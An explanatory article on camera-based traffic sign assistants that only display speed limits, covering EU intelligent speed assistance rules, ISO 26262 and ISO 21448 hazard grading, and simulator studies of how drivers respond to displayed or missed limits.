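# Traffic sign recognition that only informs the driver: safety relevance, auditability and attack surface

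## What a traffic sign assistant does and where it stops

A traffic sign assistant recognises road signs through a forward-facing camera, often with the help of digital map data, and shows the driver the ones that currently apply. In practice, these are mostly speed limits. The sign, or just its number, appears in the instrument cluster or in a head-up display projected onto the windscreen. The assistant does not brake, steer or cut engine power, so a wrong number can do harm only by influencing the driver. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes a traffic sign assistant that shows relevant signs but does not adapt the car's speed to them.

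According to BMW (2008), the 7 Series it launched that year was the first production car offered with a speed warning system that could read road signs. The system used the camera that already watched lane markings for the lane departure warning. *Combined Technologies From Continental and Mobileye Support the New Speed Limit Information* (The Auto Channel, 2008), a press release from the two suppliers, describes how one camera and one processor ran the speed limit display, the automatic high beam and the lane departure warning together. Sharing the hardware saved money and windscreen space, but it placed conflicting demands on the camera and required a higher frame rate than a single function would need. Sign display was therefore a fairly cheap addition to an existing camera, which probably helped it spread before any law required it.

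### From the road to the dashboard

As a car approaches a round sign with a red ring and the number 50 on a country road, its camera takes a stream of colour pictures in which the sign grows from a few pixels to a legible size. A program called a detector searches each picture for relevant objects and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one. Alagarswamy and colleagues note that one detector typically detects signs, vehicles and pedestrians, and that specialised modules then process the contents of the boxes. For a sign, the software crops the picture to the box and passes the result to a classifier.

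Classification means assigning an input to one of a fixed list of classes, here the types of sign. The classifier is usually a neural network, a program built from layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, not on rules written by a programmer. Engineers set the weights by training the network. They run pictures with known labels (the training data) through it, compare its output with the labels, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The trained network computes a score for each class from the pixels of a new picture, and the class with the highest score is the result, for instance "speed limit 50".

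For their own tests, Alagarswamy and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on a public collection of German sign photographs with 43 classes. If a sign belongs to none of these classes, the network will assign it a wrong one unless a later step discards the result as too weak. The label also does not show whether the sign applies to this car, since a 50 sign for a parallel slip road looks the same as one for the main carriageway.

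Not every design follows this exact order. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) outlines a version that first separates the picture by colour, then selects the regions where signs are likely, and finally applies a neural network.

A single picture is weak evidence for what to display, so the software can compare several before it accepts a result. For example, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second captures 30 of a sign that stays in clear view for one second. The software also has to store the result, because the sign leaves the camera's view at about the moment its limit begins to apply. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study of commercial systems, found that they commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position, a design known as spatial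 memorisation.

The system usually combines the camera reading with map data before showing the driver anything. Satellite positioning places the car on a stretch of road for which the map stores a limit, and the software reconciles that limit with the camera reading. Continental told Automotive Fleet that the 2008 system verified the camera reading against navigation data before displaying it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which contains the detailed EU rules on speed assistance, states in its preamble that if the sources conflict, a real sign with a number on it should always take precedence over any other information in the vehicle.

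The same regulation governs the last step, the display. It must be in the driver's direct field of view and legible day and night. The manufacturer can choose a mark on the speedometer, a symbol resembling the road sign, or plain text with the unit. The display must show the limit at least whenever the car exceeds it, so a car can comply and still show nothing to a driver who stays below the limit. When the system cannot obtain a limit, it must give the driver a separate signal, and if the display then shows an assumed number, it must put a question mark beside the number. If the system fails outright, a different warning lights up.

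### The limit shown and the limit that applies

The European Commission distinguishes the applicable speed limit from the perceived speed limit. The applicable limit is the highest speed the law permits on a given road for that category of vehicle. The perceived limit is the value the car's system has determined. The driver must obey the applicable limit but sees only the perceived one. The regulation defines the perceived limit as the applicable limit "as obtained by the speed limit determination system", without mentioning that the system may have obtained the wrong value.

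The displayed limit can differ from the legal limit because of an error, such as when the classifier reads a 50 as an 80 or a lorry hides a sign from the camera. The two can also differ when the system works as designed. Many limits are implicit, meaning that they follow from a sign without a number, such as a town entry sign, or from national law alone. The system has to know the country's rules to turn these into a number. Some national limits also depend on circumstances that a camera and a map do not supply. The Commission's examples include trailers, weather, time of day, time of year and the driver's age or experience. For all of these, the system need not work out the correct limit and must default to the most common condition in normal driving. Where national law sets a lower motorway limit for rain, a car may therefore display the dry-weather limit when it is raining and still meet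 the requirements.

The rules leave responsibility for this gap with the driver. The preamble warns that a system may encounter missing, vandalised, manipulated and badly placed signs, and describes speed assistance as a "best-effort driver assistance system". The owner's manual must explain that the system's indications do not change the limit actually in force. This allocates legal responsibility clearly enough, but a driver who glances at an "80" on the display on an unfamiliar road may have no practical way to notice that the actual limit is different.

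### Information, warning and speed control

EU law separates intelligent speed assistance (ISA), now mandatory in new vehicles, into three functions, and display is only one of them. The information function determines the perceived speed limit and communicates it to the driver. The warning function alerts the driver when the car exceeds that limit. The speed control function tries to keep the car at or below the limit, mainly by reducing the power that reaches the wheels. An ISA system must have the information function and either of the other two.

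A traffic sign assistant in the strict sense therefore provides only the information function, which does not satisfy the ISA requirement. In the explanatory memorandum to the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.6.2021* (2021), the Commission gave as its reason that it estimated a purely visual system to be 20% less effective, because drivers miss the visual alerts. Manufacturers could instead choose among four kinds of feedback, all of which the driver can override: an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot, an automatic reduction in engine power, a flashing symbol followed by a sound, or a flashing symbol followed by a vibrating pedal.

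The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes ISA mandatory. Since 6 July 2022, authorities have had to refuse type approval, the official approval a vehicle type needs before sale, to new types without ISA. Since 7 July 2024, the requirement has covered every new car, van, lorry and bus, including those of older types. According to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, it does not apply to vehicles registered before that date. Many cars on the road therefore still have only a display, or no sign recognition at all.

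A car with approved ISA can also behave like one with a simple traffic sign assistant, which only informs the driver. The driver may switch off the warning or the speed control and keep the display, and the car may continue to show the limit even when ISA is entirely off. The full system switches back on the next time the driver starts the car.

### A car at 80 km/h passes a 50 sign

A car travelling at a steady 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, passes a sign that lowers the limit to 50 km/h, and the driver does not react. The European Commission's rules require the system to determine the new limit no later than 2.0 seconds after a manufacturer-declared reference point on the car has passed the sign. In that time the car covers 22.2 × 2.0 = 44.4 metres, so the display can still show 80 for up to 44 metres beyond the sign and comply with the rules.

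What happens next depends on which function the car has. The table gives the latest moments the regulation allows, and the car's distance from the sign at each one if it keeps driving at 80 km/h.

| Event | Function | Latest time after the sign | Distance at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display shows 50 | Information | 2.0 s | 44 m |
| Symbol starts to flash | Warning | 3.5 s | 78 m |
| Sound or pedal vibration follows | Warning | 5.0 s | 111 m |
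| Car starts to reduce speed | Speed control | 3.5 s | 78 m |

The later rows come from adding the permitted delays. A visual warning must start within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the perceived limit, which happens here when the limit changes to 50. The wait for the sound falls from 6 seconds for a driver just over the limit to 3 seconds for one at 130% of it or more. A driver doing 80 in a 50 zone is at 160%, so the 3-second wait applies.

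Speed control must begin within 1.5 seconds and may slow the car by no more than 3.0 metres per second squared. Slowing from 80 to 50 km/h at that rate takes another 50 metres, so a car whose speed control starts at the latest permitted moment reaches 50 no sooner than about 128 metres past the sign. Gentler slowing, which the rules also allow, takes longer. If the system only informs the driver, the sequence ends at the first row, where the displayed number changes, and the car continues at 80 until the driver slows it.

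The times in the table are upper limits, and a good system will be quicker. Still, many drivers notice that the new limit appears only as they pass the sign, although the camera must have had it in view earlier. One reason is that a speed limit generally applies in law only from the sign onwards. A display that switched to 50 a hundred metres before the sign would show a perceived limit different from the applicable one over that stretch, and a display that switched early when approaching an 80 sign at the end of a village would show 80 while the driver still had to keep to 50. Storing the sign until the car reaches it avoids both errors, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* gives passing the sign's position as its example of when the stored result has served its purpose. The regulation also starts timing at that point, so showing the limit earlier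 gives a manufacturer no advantage in approval.

The display confirms a speed limit but does little to prepare the driver for it. A driver who wants to be at 50 km/h by the time they reach the sign has to read it themselves. Advance notice is technically possible, and in 2008 BMW promised alerts to "any impending speed restriction", but the EU rules do not require it.

### Outside driving automation, inside automated cars

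The SAE J3016 standard grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes the levels. Level 0 is no automation. At level 1 the system takes over either steering or acceleration in certain situations, and at level 2 it takes over both, while the human remains responsible for the rest of the driving. At level 3 the system drives in certain situations, and the human must take control when prompted. At level 4 the system needs no human intervention in the situations it was designed for, and level 5 covers all situations. A function that only displays a speed limit belongs at level 0, however sophisticated its neural network is, because it takes over neither steering nor acceleration.

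Cars higher on this scale still have the display, mainly because a person still drives them much of the time. The level 3 systems that the BSI describes as in ordinary use in Germany at the start of 2022 could drive on a motorway at low speed in good weather; for the rest of the journey, the human needed to know the speed limit as much as any other driver. EU law likewise defines an "automated vehicle" as one that moves without continuous supervision for certain periods, but for which driver intervention "is still expected or required". ISA may switch itself off, without telling the driver, while an automated system that also monitors and responds to the surroundings controls the speed.

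The recognition software may well keep running during that time, because an automated system needs the speed limit too. Carlton and Eshete describe sign recognition as one capability whose use changes with the level of automation, from showing the sign on the dashboard at lower levels to responding to it at higher ones. Alagarswamy and colleagues also consider feeding their sign assistant's output into a system that regulates the car's speed. The same camera and classifier can make the same misreading in both uses, but when the sign is only displayed, the driver still decides whether to change speed in response.

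## Rating safety relevance when the car does not act on the sign

The argument for treating a sign display as a minor risk depends on the driver. Alagarswamy and colleagues, from the car parts supplier ZF, the BSI and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, compared ten driving functions and rated the traffic sign assistant's safety relevance as "low". They rated all ten functions on five scales to choose one on which to try out audit requirements for neural networks.

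Safety relevance, rated none, low, medium or high, describes how much the function matters for the safety of the whole vehicle system. Complexity and auditability are rated together, from simple to complex, based on the testing an examiner must do before judging the remaining risk. Attack applicability, rated from simple to unrealistic, reflects how well an attack scales, whether researchers have published or demonstrated one, and what access an attacker needs. Required resources, rated from low to high, describe what is needed to build an example system, including data sets, model size and computing power. Generalizability, also rated from low to high, estimates how far results would apply to functions with similar sensors, recognition software or influence on the car's movements.

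| Function | Safety relevance | Complexity / auditability | Attack applicability | Required resources | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | High | Complex | Medium | High | High |
| Lane keeping | High | Medium | Simple | Medium | Medium |
| Lane changing | High | Complex | Medium | High | High |
| Adaptive cruise control | High | Medium | Complex | High | Medium |
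| Global path planning | None | Simple | Unrealistic | High | Low |
| Traffic sign assistant | Low | Simple | Simple | Low | Medium |
| Driver monitoring | Medium | Medium | Unrealistic | Medium | Low |
| Map-based localization | High | Medium | Complex | High | Low |
| Road user detection | High | Complex | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Behaviour prediction | High | Complex | Unrealistic | Medium | Low |

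Each rating is relative to the other nine functions, as the authors point out. Seven of the ten have high safety relevance, so "low" places the sign assistant below emergency braking and lane keeping, and above only global path planning, which chooses the route. Compared with the radio and the seat heating, the same display would rank near the top. The "simple" rating on the attack scale is also a comparative estimate, not a measurement on cars on sale.

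The team rated the sign assistant's safety relevance as low and marked it as only partly suitable on that criterion, because they would have preferred a function that matters more for safety. They dropped global path planning, driver monitoring and behaviour prediction, mainly because attacks on them seemed unrealistic. They then dropped four more functions that typically need larger models and have fewer suitable data sets. That left lane keeping, road user detection and the sign assistant. They chose the sign assistant because it was the simplest, which let them test more requirements with the resources they had. The paper gives no accident scenario or failure rate to support the low rating.

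In the table, a function's safety relevance seems to depend more on how its output is used than on whether the function itself moves the car. Like the sign assistant, map-based localization, road user detection and behaviour prediction do not steer or brake. They only supply information to functions that do, and all three have high safety relevance. Driver monitoring warns a human, much as the sign assistant informs one, and is still rated medium.

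### How ISO 26262 arrives at a grade

A manufacturer cannot tell from a relative rating alone how carefully to build the function. The car industry uses ISO 26262 for that, a standard on hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The standard defines harm as physical injury to people. Schildbach (2018) notes in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that damage to the car does not count. By the same definition, a speeding fine does not count either.

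Analysts list possible malfunctions and combine each one with a driving situation. They rate each combination, called a hazardous event, on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often cars are in the situation, regardless of how often the fault occurs. In its analysis of a generic lane-centring system, the US road safety agency NHTSA used E4 for situations that take up more than 10% of operating time.

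Controllability ratings run from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the standard's definition of controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. These people can include passengers and others near the car. Schildbach adds that the rating assumes an average driver in suitable condition with ordinary training.

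If none of the three classes is zero, the analyst adds up the numbers. A sum S + E + C of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum of 6 or less gives QM, and so does any zero, whatever the other classes are. QM means that normal engineering practice is enough and the standard demands no special safety measures. For events of the highest severity, S3, the rule produces these grades:

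| Exposure | C0 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | QM | B | C | D |
| E3 | QM | A | B | C |
| E2 | QM | QM | A | B |
| E1 | QM | QM | QM | A |

In the top row, the grade jumps from QM at C0 to ASIL B at C1, because C0 excludes the event from the sum. Each further controllability class raises the grade by one. A failure that can kill in an everyday situation therefore requires only ordinary engineering if it is rated "controllable in general" (C0), but ASIL B if it is rated "simply controllable" (C1).

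Assumptions about the driver can change a hazard's grade considerably. In NHTSA's analysis, an unexpected loss of lane centring in a level 2 car received ASIL B if the driver was engaged and ASIL D if not. The agency included the disengaged driver because drivers had reportedly misused such systems despite warnings in the owner's manual. It also stresses that a low grade does not make a hazard less severe. A potentially fatal hazard can still be rated QM if the situation is rare or the driver can control it.

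### A display of 100 beside a school

Suppose a car passes a 30 sign near a school and the display shows 100. Children are walking along the road, and the accident to consider is the car hitting one who steps out. This can happen even if the driver just carries on at 50, far below the displayed limit.

With a reaction time of one second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car at 30 km/h stops in about 13 metres, 8.3 of them while the driver reacts and 4.3 under braking. At 50 km/h, the car travels 13.9 metres before braking starts. If a child steps out 13 metres ahead, the car at 30 km/h stops just short, but the car at 50 km/h hits the child at full speed, which is rated S3 for severity.

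Exposure depends on how the analyst describes the situation. Driving in town with pedestrians nearby probably takes up more than a tenth of many cars' operating time, which makes it E4. Passing a school just as lessons begin takes up far less, so an analyst could defend E3 or E2. At C1, the grade then falls from ASIL B to A or QM, though the car and the street are the same. NHTSA notes that the standard requires the highest grade found across all situations, so the broad description determines the grade if the analyst includes it. Catalogues also limit the analyst's choice of description. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), the German car industry association VDA has used statistical data to derive exposure classes for representative situations. However, the paper also quotes a warning that bias can make ASIL ratings inconsistent.

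With S3 and E4 fixed, the grade depends on controllability. If drivers in general would disregard the 100 and slow down anyway, the event is C0 and the grade is QM. If avoiding the harm is easy but can't be taken for granted, the event is C1 and the grade is ASIL B. At C2, the grade would be ASIL C.

When the car only displays the sign, an absurd misreading is easier for the driver to notice, because a 100 in a school street contradicts everything else in view. Analyses written for automated vehicles do not take this into account. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) ranks misreadings by probability multiplied by severity. In its ranking, misreading a 20 as a 70 is dangerous, while misreading a school crossing as a cycle crossing is fairly benign, since both signs alert the driver. It leaves out the usual third factor,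 the chance of detecting the failure before it does harm.

In a car that only displays the sign, the driver can notice a wrong reading, and larger errors are easier to notice. A 50 shown in a 30 zone looks plausible on a town street, so it may well be more dangerous than a 100. A manufacturer that analyses only the extreme case could conclude that drivers will always notice, and so underrate the hazard.

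### Too high, too low or nothing at all

To find malfunctions, NHTSA's analysts used a list of guidewords, including "more than intended", "less than intended", "loss of function" and "locked function". For a sign display, "more than intended" describes the school case. "Locked function" often has the same effect. If the camera misses a sign lowering the limit from 50 to 30, the display may keep showing 50, and the driver cannot tell whether the system missed the sign or misread it.

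A limit shown too low, say 30 on a country road where 100 applies, mostly just delays and frustrates the driver. It can cause harm if the driver brakes hard with another car close behind. But the driver has little reason to brake sharply on a visibly open road with moving traffic, and the driver behind can also react, which counts towards controllability. A C0 rating is therefore much easier to justify here than beside the school.

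If the display shows nothing and the driver realises this, they are in the same position as someone whose car lacks the function. The EU rules address this with the separate signal for an unknown limit. A blank display also suits ISO 26262, which, as Schildbach observes, tacitly assumes that a vehicle reaches a safe state once it detects a fault and switches the function off. But the fault is hard to detect when the classifier assigns a high score to the wrong sign, because the software then has no obvious reason to blank the display.

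### The argument for C0

An analyst who wants to rate a wrong speed limit on the display as C0 has to argue roughly that the driver will see the real sign, notice that the display differs, trust the sign and drive at the applicable limit, so the error has no consequences. Similarly, in NHTSA's report, an unintended sideways movement may get a lower grade as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, because the analysts assume that a driver with faulty brakes can still steer. For the display, the roadside sign would be the working backup.

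The driver is a poor backup for the camera when the same conditions stop both from seeing a sign. They see the sign from almost the same place, so a lorry that hides it from the camera will often hide it from the driver too. Snow, overgrown branches and low sun can also affect both. ISO 26262 allows redundant elements to share a safety requirement at lower grades only if they are sufficiently independent, and a driver's view of a hidden sign would hardly qualify. The driver may also have been looking at the mirror, or at a child, while the sign was legible. Some signs only imply a limit, so a visitor can see a town entry sign clearly and not know what limit it stands for in that country. The driver is a better backup when only the classifier fails, since a person may clearly read a sign that a network misreads.

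Even a driver who has read the sign has to notice that the displayed limit differs from it. The display may change up to two seconds after the car has passed the sign, so the driver has to remember the 30 and compare it with the new number. A sound can help. Where an ISA display shows the limit even to drivers below it, the European Commission requires a subtle audible notification each time the perceived limit changes. However, the driver may be able to turn this sound off permanently, and it does not play if the camera misses the sign and the number stays the same.

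Drivers trust a road sign least when they can think of a reason why the display might be right. A driver who remembers a 30 sign but now sees 50 on the display may conclude that the restriction has ended, that the sign was meant for a side road, or that the map contains newer information, and each of these is sometimes true. Drivers also get little practice in doubting a display that has been right for months. How often they follow a wrong number has to be measured and cannot be derived from a risk table.

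If all three premises fail, the driver still watches the road. A driver passing the school at 50 can ease off the accelerator as soon as they see children, and this also counts towards controllability. That is a good reason to stop at C1, but it does not justify C0, because the stopping distances leave a driver at 50 no room to correct the mistake when a child steps out close to the car. To reach QM for a believable wrong speed limit on a street with many pedestrians, a manufacturer would therefore need either evidence that drivers disregard such errors or a lower exposure class.

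### Harm without a fault

Under ISO 26262, it matters why the display shows the wrong number. If a memory error changes the number or the screen freezes, the system has malfunctioned. But when the classifier reads a dirty 30 as an 80, all the hardware and software may have worked as designed. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that contains the risk assessment, explicitly excludes the nominal performance of systems from its scope. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this approach assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. That assumption does not hold for a neural network, which will still misread some signs when nothing is broken.

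For ASIL B, Schildbach gives a target of 100 random hardware failures per billion hours, or one in ten million hours. As a rough comparison, a classifier that misreads one sign in a thousand, in a car that passes ten signs an hour, makes a mistake every hundred hours. If the car is driven for 300 hours a year, it shows a wrong limit about three times a year. The manufacturer could still meet the ASIL B target, because these mistakes are not hardware failures.

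ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes SOTIF as dealing with hazards from correct but inadequate function. The standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could well mean a driver who stops reading signs and relies on the display. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so a 30 sign that the network misreads because of mud falls under ISO 21448, while the same misreading caused by an attacker's sticker arguably falls under the security standards.

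It is less clear whether a pure display falls within the standard's scope. ISO (2022) applies the standard to functions for which proper situational awareness is essential to safety, especially emergency interventions and driving automation of levels 1 to 5. A level 0 display is neither, although the word "especially" leaves the list open. A manufacturer therefore has to decide whether the displayed limit is essential to safety before it knows whether to carry out the analysis, even though the analysis would help it make that decision.

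In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that engineers wrongly take a QM grade as proof that a component has no hazards of this kind. They describe ISO 21448 as requiring further examination of a hazard when severity and controllability are both above zero, though in another passage they say either one is enough. Neither version includes exposure. If an analyst classes the school example as S3, E2 and C1, ISO 26262 gives QM, but ISO 21448 still requires the manufacturer to examine what risk remains and whether it is acceptable.

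Their worked example is a level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the system may engage where the driver still needs to steer. The ISO 26262 analysis gave QM on the grounds that the driver remains responsible, which is much the same reasoning as for the sign display. The ISO 21448 analysis of the same feature gave S2 and C2, and they added a requirement for diverse ways of checking that the car is on a suitable road. They assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not calculate it, so the example illustrates the procedure better than the size of the danger.

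ISO 21448 also allows a function's benefits to be considered. One of the acceptance principles that Abbaspour and colleagues list, positive risk balance, compares the new risks with the overall gain in safety. A display that stops many drivers from speeding unintentionally and misleads a few could pass such a test. ISO 26262's sum contains no term for accidents prevented. The two standards rate a single hazard in similar ways, though. *Risk Management Core* (2023) found that ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for risk evaluation, so rating a hazard under ISO 21448 again requires judging what the driver will notice.

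### From information to speed control

The table shows the consequences of misreading a sign in five designs, for a car travelling below 100 km/h in a 30 km/h zone or at 100 km/h on an open road.

| Design | System reads 100 where 30 applies | System reads 30 where 100 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Wrong number, speed unchanged | Wrong number, speed unchanged |
| Display and chime | No warning | Chime sounds, speed unchanged |
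| Display and stiffer accelerator pedal | No resistance | Pedal pushes back, car slows unless the driver presses harder |
| Cruise control that adopts the limit after confirmation | Accelerates if the driver accepts 100 | Slows if the driver accepts 30 |
| Cruise control that adopts the limit automatically | Accelerates towards 100 | Slows towards 30 |

A chime does not make the wrong number itself more dangerous, but it can change the driver's habits. A driver who has learned to slow down when it sounds may take silence as a sign that their speed is fine, and the chime stays silent beside the school. The stiffer pedal has the same weakness when the perceived limit is too high. When the perceived limit is too low, the pedal comes close to controlling the car, because a driver who keeps the same pressure on it will slow down as it stiffens. EU law still counts it as a warning.

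When cruise control waits for the driver to confirm a detected speed limit, the driver still decides, but accepting a number takes less thought than choosing a speed. A driver who has confirmed twenty correct limits on a journey may confirm the next one without looking for the sign. Most drivers would presumably reject a limit of 100 on a school street, but they would be more likely to accept an incorrect 50.

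With automatic adoption, an error takes effect without any action by the driver. If the car accelerates from 30 km/h at a moderate 1.5 metres per second squared, it reaches 34 km/h after 0.7 seconds and 84 km/h after 10. NHTSA cites both times for disengaged drivers, who in some studies took about 0.7 seconds to respond with the steering after a warning and in others took on the order of 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. The driver can feel the car accelerate, which is a stronger cue than a number on a display, and an attentive driver will brake almost at once. That justifies C1, which with S3 and E4 gives ASIL B, but a driver who is not watching would push the grade towards D.

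Alagarswamy and colleagues give a lower rating. They say the sign assistant might be classed as ASIL A if its output went to an automated system that regulates speed within a certain range, based on signs and additional parameters. They assumed this rating to choose requirements for their trial audit and did not derive it from severity, exposure and controllability. At S3 and C1, ASIL A corresponds to E3. The limited range and the additional parameters could also justify a lower rating, because a system that checks the sign against the type of road need not accelerate to 100 in a residential street.

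Under the EU rules on ISA, a car approved only with warnings may still slow down automatically because it has misread a sign. This can happen while ordinary cruise control holds the speed. The driver's foot need not be on the accelerator then, so a warning through the pedal could go unnoticed. For cars without a speed control function, the European Commission therefore prohibits pedal warnings at such times. The system must instead either try to reduce the speed to the perceived limit, for instance by disengaging cruise control or reducing engine power, or give a visual warning followed by a sound. In cars with a speed control function, that function continues to apply unless the manufacturer substitutes the same visual and audible warning. These rules only concern excess speed and do not require any car to accelerate when the perceived limit rises, so the acceleration in the school example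 would be the manufacturer's own addition.

At higher levels of automation, the safety argument can no longer rely on the driver. Shinde and colleagues note that the controllability classes presuppose an attentive driver and cannot apply directly at levels 4 and 5. Schildbach expects the rating to be usually C3 from level 3 upwards, which gives ASIL D for a potentially fatal error in an everyday situation. Carlton and Eshete, whose risk profile covers sign recognition from level 3 upwards, accordingly treat a malfunction as potentially fatal.

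Because all these designs can share one classifier, suppliers have an incentive to build it for the stricter uses. A product leaflet from the engineering company FEV, *Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), advertises "ASIL ready" software. Manufacturers do not always welcome stricter requirements. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) describes components that cost more because they must meet stringent requirements once a manufacturer installs them in an automated vehicle, even though they contribute nothing to automation and fail in the same ways as before.

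Even in an ordinary car, sharing hardware can raise the safety standard a sign display must meet. Schildbach explains that when several programs run on one control unit, developers must build all of them to the highest ASIL any of them requires, unless they can show that the programs cannot interfere with each other. If a sign display shares a control unit with emergency braking, its developers must either meet the braking function's ASIL or show that the two programs are isolated from each other, even if a wrong number on the dashboard would rate only QM by itself.

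## How drivers respond to a displayed limit, right or wrong

A C0 rating for a wrong number on the display depends on drivers catching the error. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, fewer than half of the drivers stepped in when the car missed a sign. That car controlled its own speed, so the result is hard to transfer to a system that only displays the limit. Most other research on speed displays has tested whether a correct number makes people drive more slowly.

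### What a correct limit does to speed

Displaying a correct limit has a small effect, mainly on slower roads and when a sound or vibration accompanies the number. Starkey, Charlton and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers' response to speed warnings provided by a smart phone app*, had 104 people in New Zealand drive 26 km of rural road in a simulator. Four groups used the app, which showed the limit on a phone on the centre console and flashed the number after the driver had been at least 4 km/h over it for three seconds. The phone also beeped for two of these groups, and a control group drove with a blank screen. In the 60 km/h zone, both groups with the beep drove more slowly than the control group, but the two groups with only the flashing number did not differ reliably from it. In the 80 and 100 km/h zones, none of the groups differed reliably.

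Starkey and colleagues conclude that all four versions of the app improved compliance, but their comparisons with the control group support this only for the versions with sound, and only in one zone. The silent versions did not do reliably worse than those with sound, though, and with about 20 drivers in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A silent display may therefore help a little or not at all.

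Drivers also hardly looked at the phone. Among 17 further participants whose eye movements the team analysed, even those who had to tap in each new limit spent only 0.4% of the drive looking at it, or about five seconds in 20 minutes. Participants overall spent almost 9% of the drive looking at the speedometer. A driver who does not look at a displayed limit cannot be misled by it, but a number next to the speedometer would presumably get more glances than a phone well to the side.

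A correct display may not slow drivers. In *Evaluation of Driver Performance and Distraction during use of in-vehicle Signing Information*, 60 people drove 24 miles in a simulator with and without a mobile device that announced new speed zones, school zones, roadworks and curves. They complied with most speed zones either way, and average speeds tended to be higher with the device on. But one of the three groups had only navigation on the device, so the in-car signs may not be the cause of the higher speeds.

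### Warning the driver or restraining the car

*ISA Interface Study* (Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues, 2020) compared warnings with intervention in a simulator in Leeds. Thirty British drivers drove the same 14 km road six times, first without ISA and then with five versions of it in varying order. Every version showed the limit on the dashboard, flashed it when the driver exceeded it and sounded a chime when the limit changed. Each version also had either a repeated beep, a pedal that pushed back, a vibrating pedal, speed control, or speed control with a vibrating pedal. The team played phone messages to make the drivers feel hurried, such as one from a courier who had almost reached their house.

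| Speed limit | Versions with a reliably lower average speed than no ISA |
|---|---|
| 20 mph | Speed control with vibrating pedal |
| 30 mph | Beep; vibrating pedal; speed control with vibrating pedal |
| 40 mph | Vibrating pedal |
| 50, 60 and 70 mph | None |

Speed control alone did not reliably lower the average speed at any limit, although it cut off the accelerator at the limit unless the driver deliberately pressed the pedal harder to override it. The drivers were probably already close to the limit, as Carsten and colleagues say British drivers generally are. In that case, a cap removes the fastest moments but barely changes the average. The study did not test a display on its own, so it cannot show how much the displayed limit contributed.

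Trials on real roads have mostly involved systems that can restrain the car. ISA-UK's *Overall Field Trial Results* (2007) covers four successive trials with a fleet of 20 cars, which participants drove daily for six months. Starkey and colleagues cite work from 2012 in which such systems lowered speeds and made them more uniform, but only while they were active. *Quantifying the Foregone Benefits of Intelligent Speed Assist*, an Australian analysis, reports reductions in speeding of up to 53% in international trials of "supportive" ISA, which restrains the car but lets the driver override it. It describes the effect of purely advisory ISA as uncertain because drivers can ignore the warnings.

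The effect of advice also fades. Starkey and colleagues describe a long trial of an advisory system in which the time drivers spent speeding fell by 75% at first and later rose to half its original level. After three years, drivers still sped less than before. The remaining benefit is considerable, but a 20-minute simulator session measures only the first, strongest phase of the effect.

### When the car misses the sign

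In *Erprobung einer kontaktanalogen Anzeige für Fahrerassistenzsysteme beim hochautomatisierten Fahren*, Weißgerber, Damböck and colleagues tested what drivers do when sign recognition fails. In a Munich simulator, 24 people drove on a motorway in a car that kept its lane and its distance from the car ahead, and adopted the speed limits it recognised. The researchers asked participants to monitor the system, correct it if necessary and keep to the limits. The system missed two of the route's 40 changes of limit. The analysis covers one of these, a drop from 120 to 100 km/h.

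Each person drove once with a head-up display and once without. From 100 metres away, the display drew a frame around every sign the system had recognised, so a sign without a frame was one the system had missed. Eye tracking showed who had looked at the missed sign.

| Response to the missed sign | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Braked or switched the system off | 11 | 10 |
| Looked at the sign but did nothing | 5 | 11 |
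| Did not look at the sign and did nothing | 8 | 3 |

More than half failed to correct the error in both drives, even though they knew that monitoring was their task. The eleven who looked at the sign without reacting are the most awkward result for the C0 argument, which assumes that drivers who see the sign will nearly always obey it. Weißgerber and colleagues could not tell whether these drivers failed to take in the number or chose to stay at 120. The researchers had programmed the cars ahead to ignore the new limit, so that brake lights would not give the error away. Only the sign therefore prompted drivers to slow to 100, against the influence of the surrounding traffic, the automation and their own inertia.

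Drivers whose car only displays the limit control the speed themselves, which probably makes them more attentive to signs than someone supervising an automated car. That would make the Munich result too pessimistic for them. But the participants had clear instructions to watch for errors, and few drivers on their way to work think of themselves as monitoring a camera. The result counts against assuming that drivers in general notice when the system misses a sign. It does not show whether they could still avoid an accident, because a driver who stays at 120 can brake when a hazard appears.

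### Display, road sign or traffic

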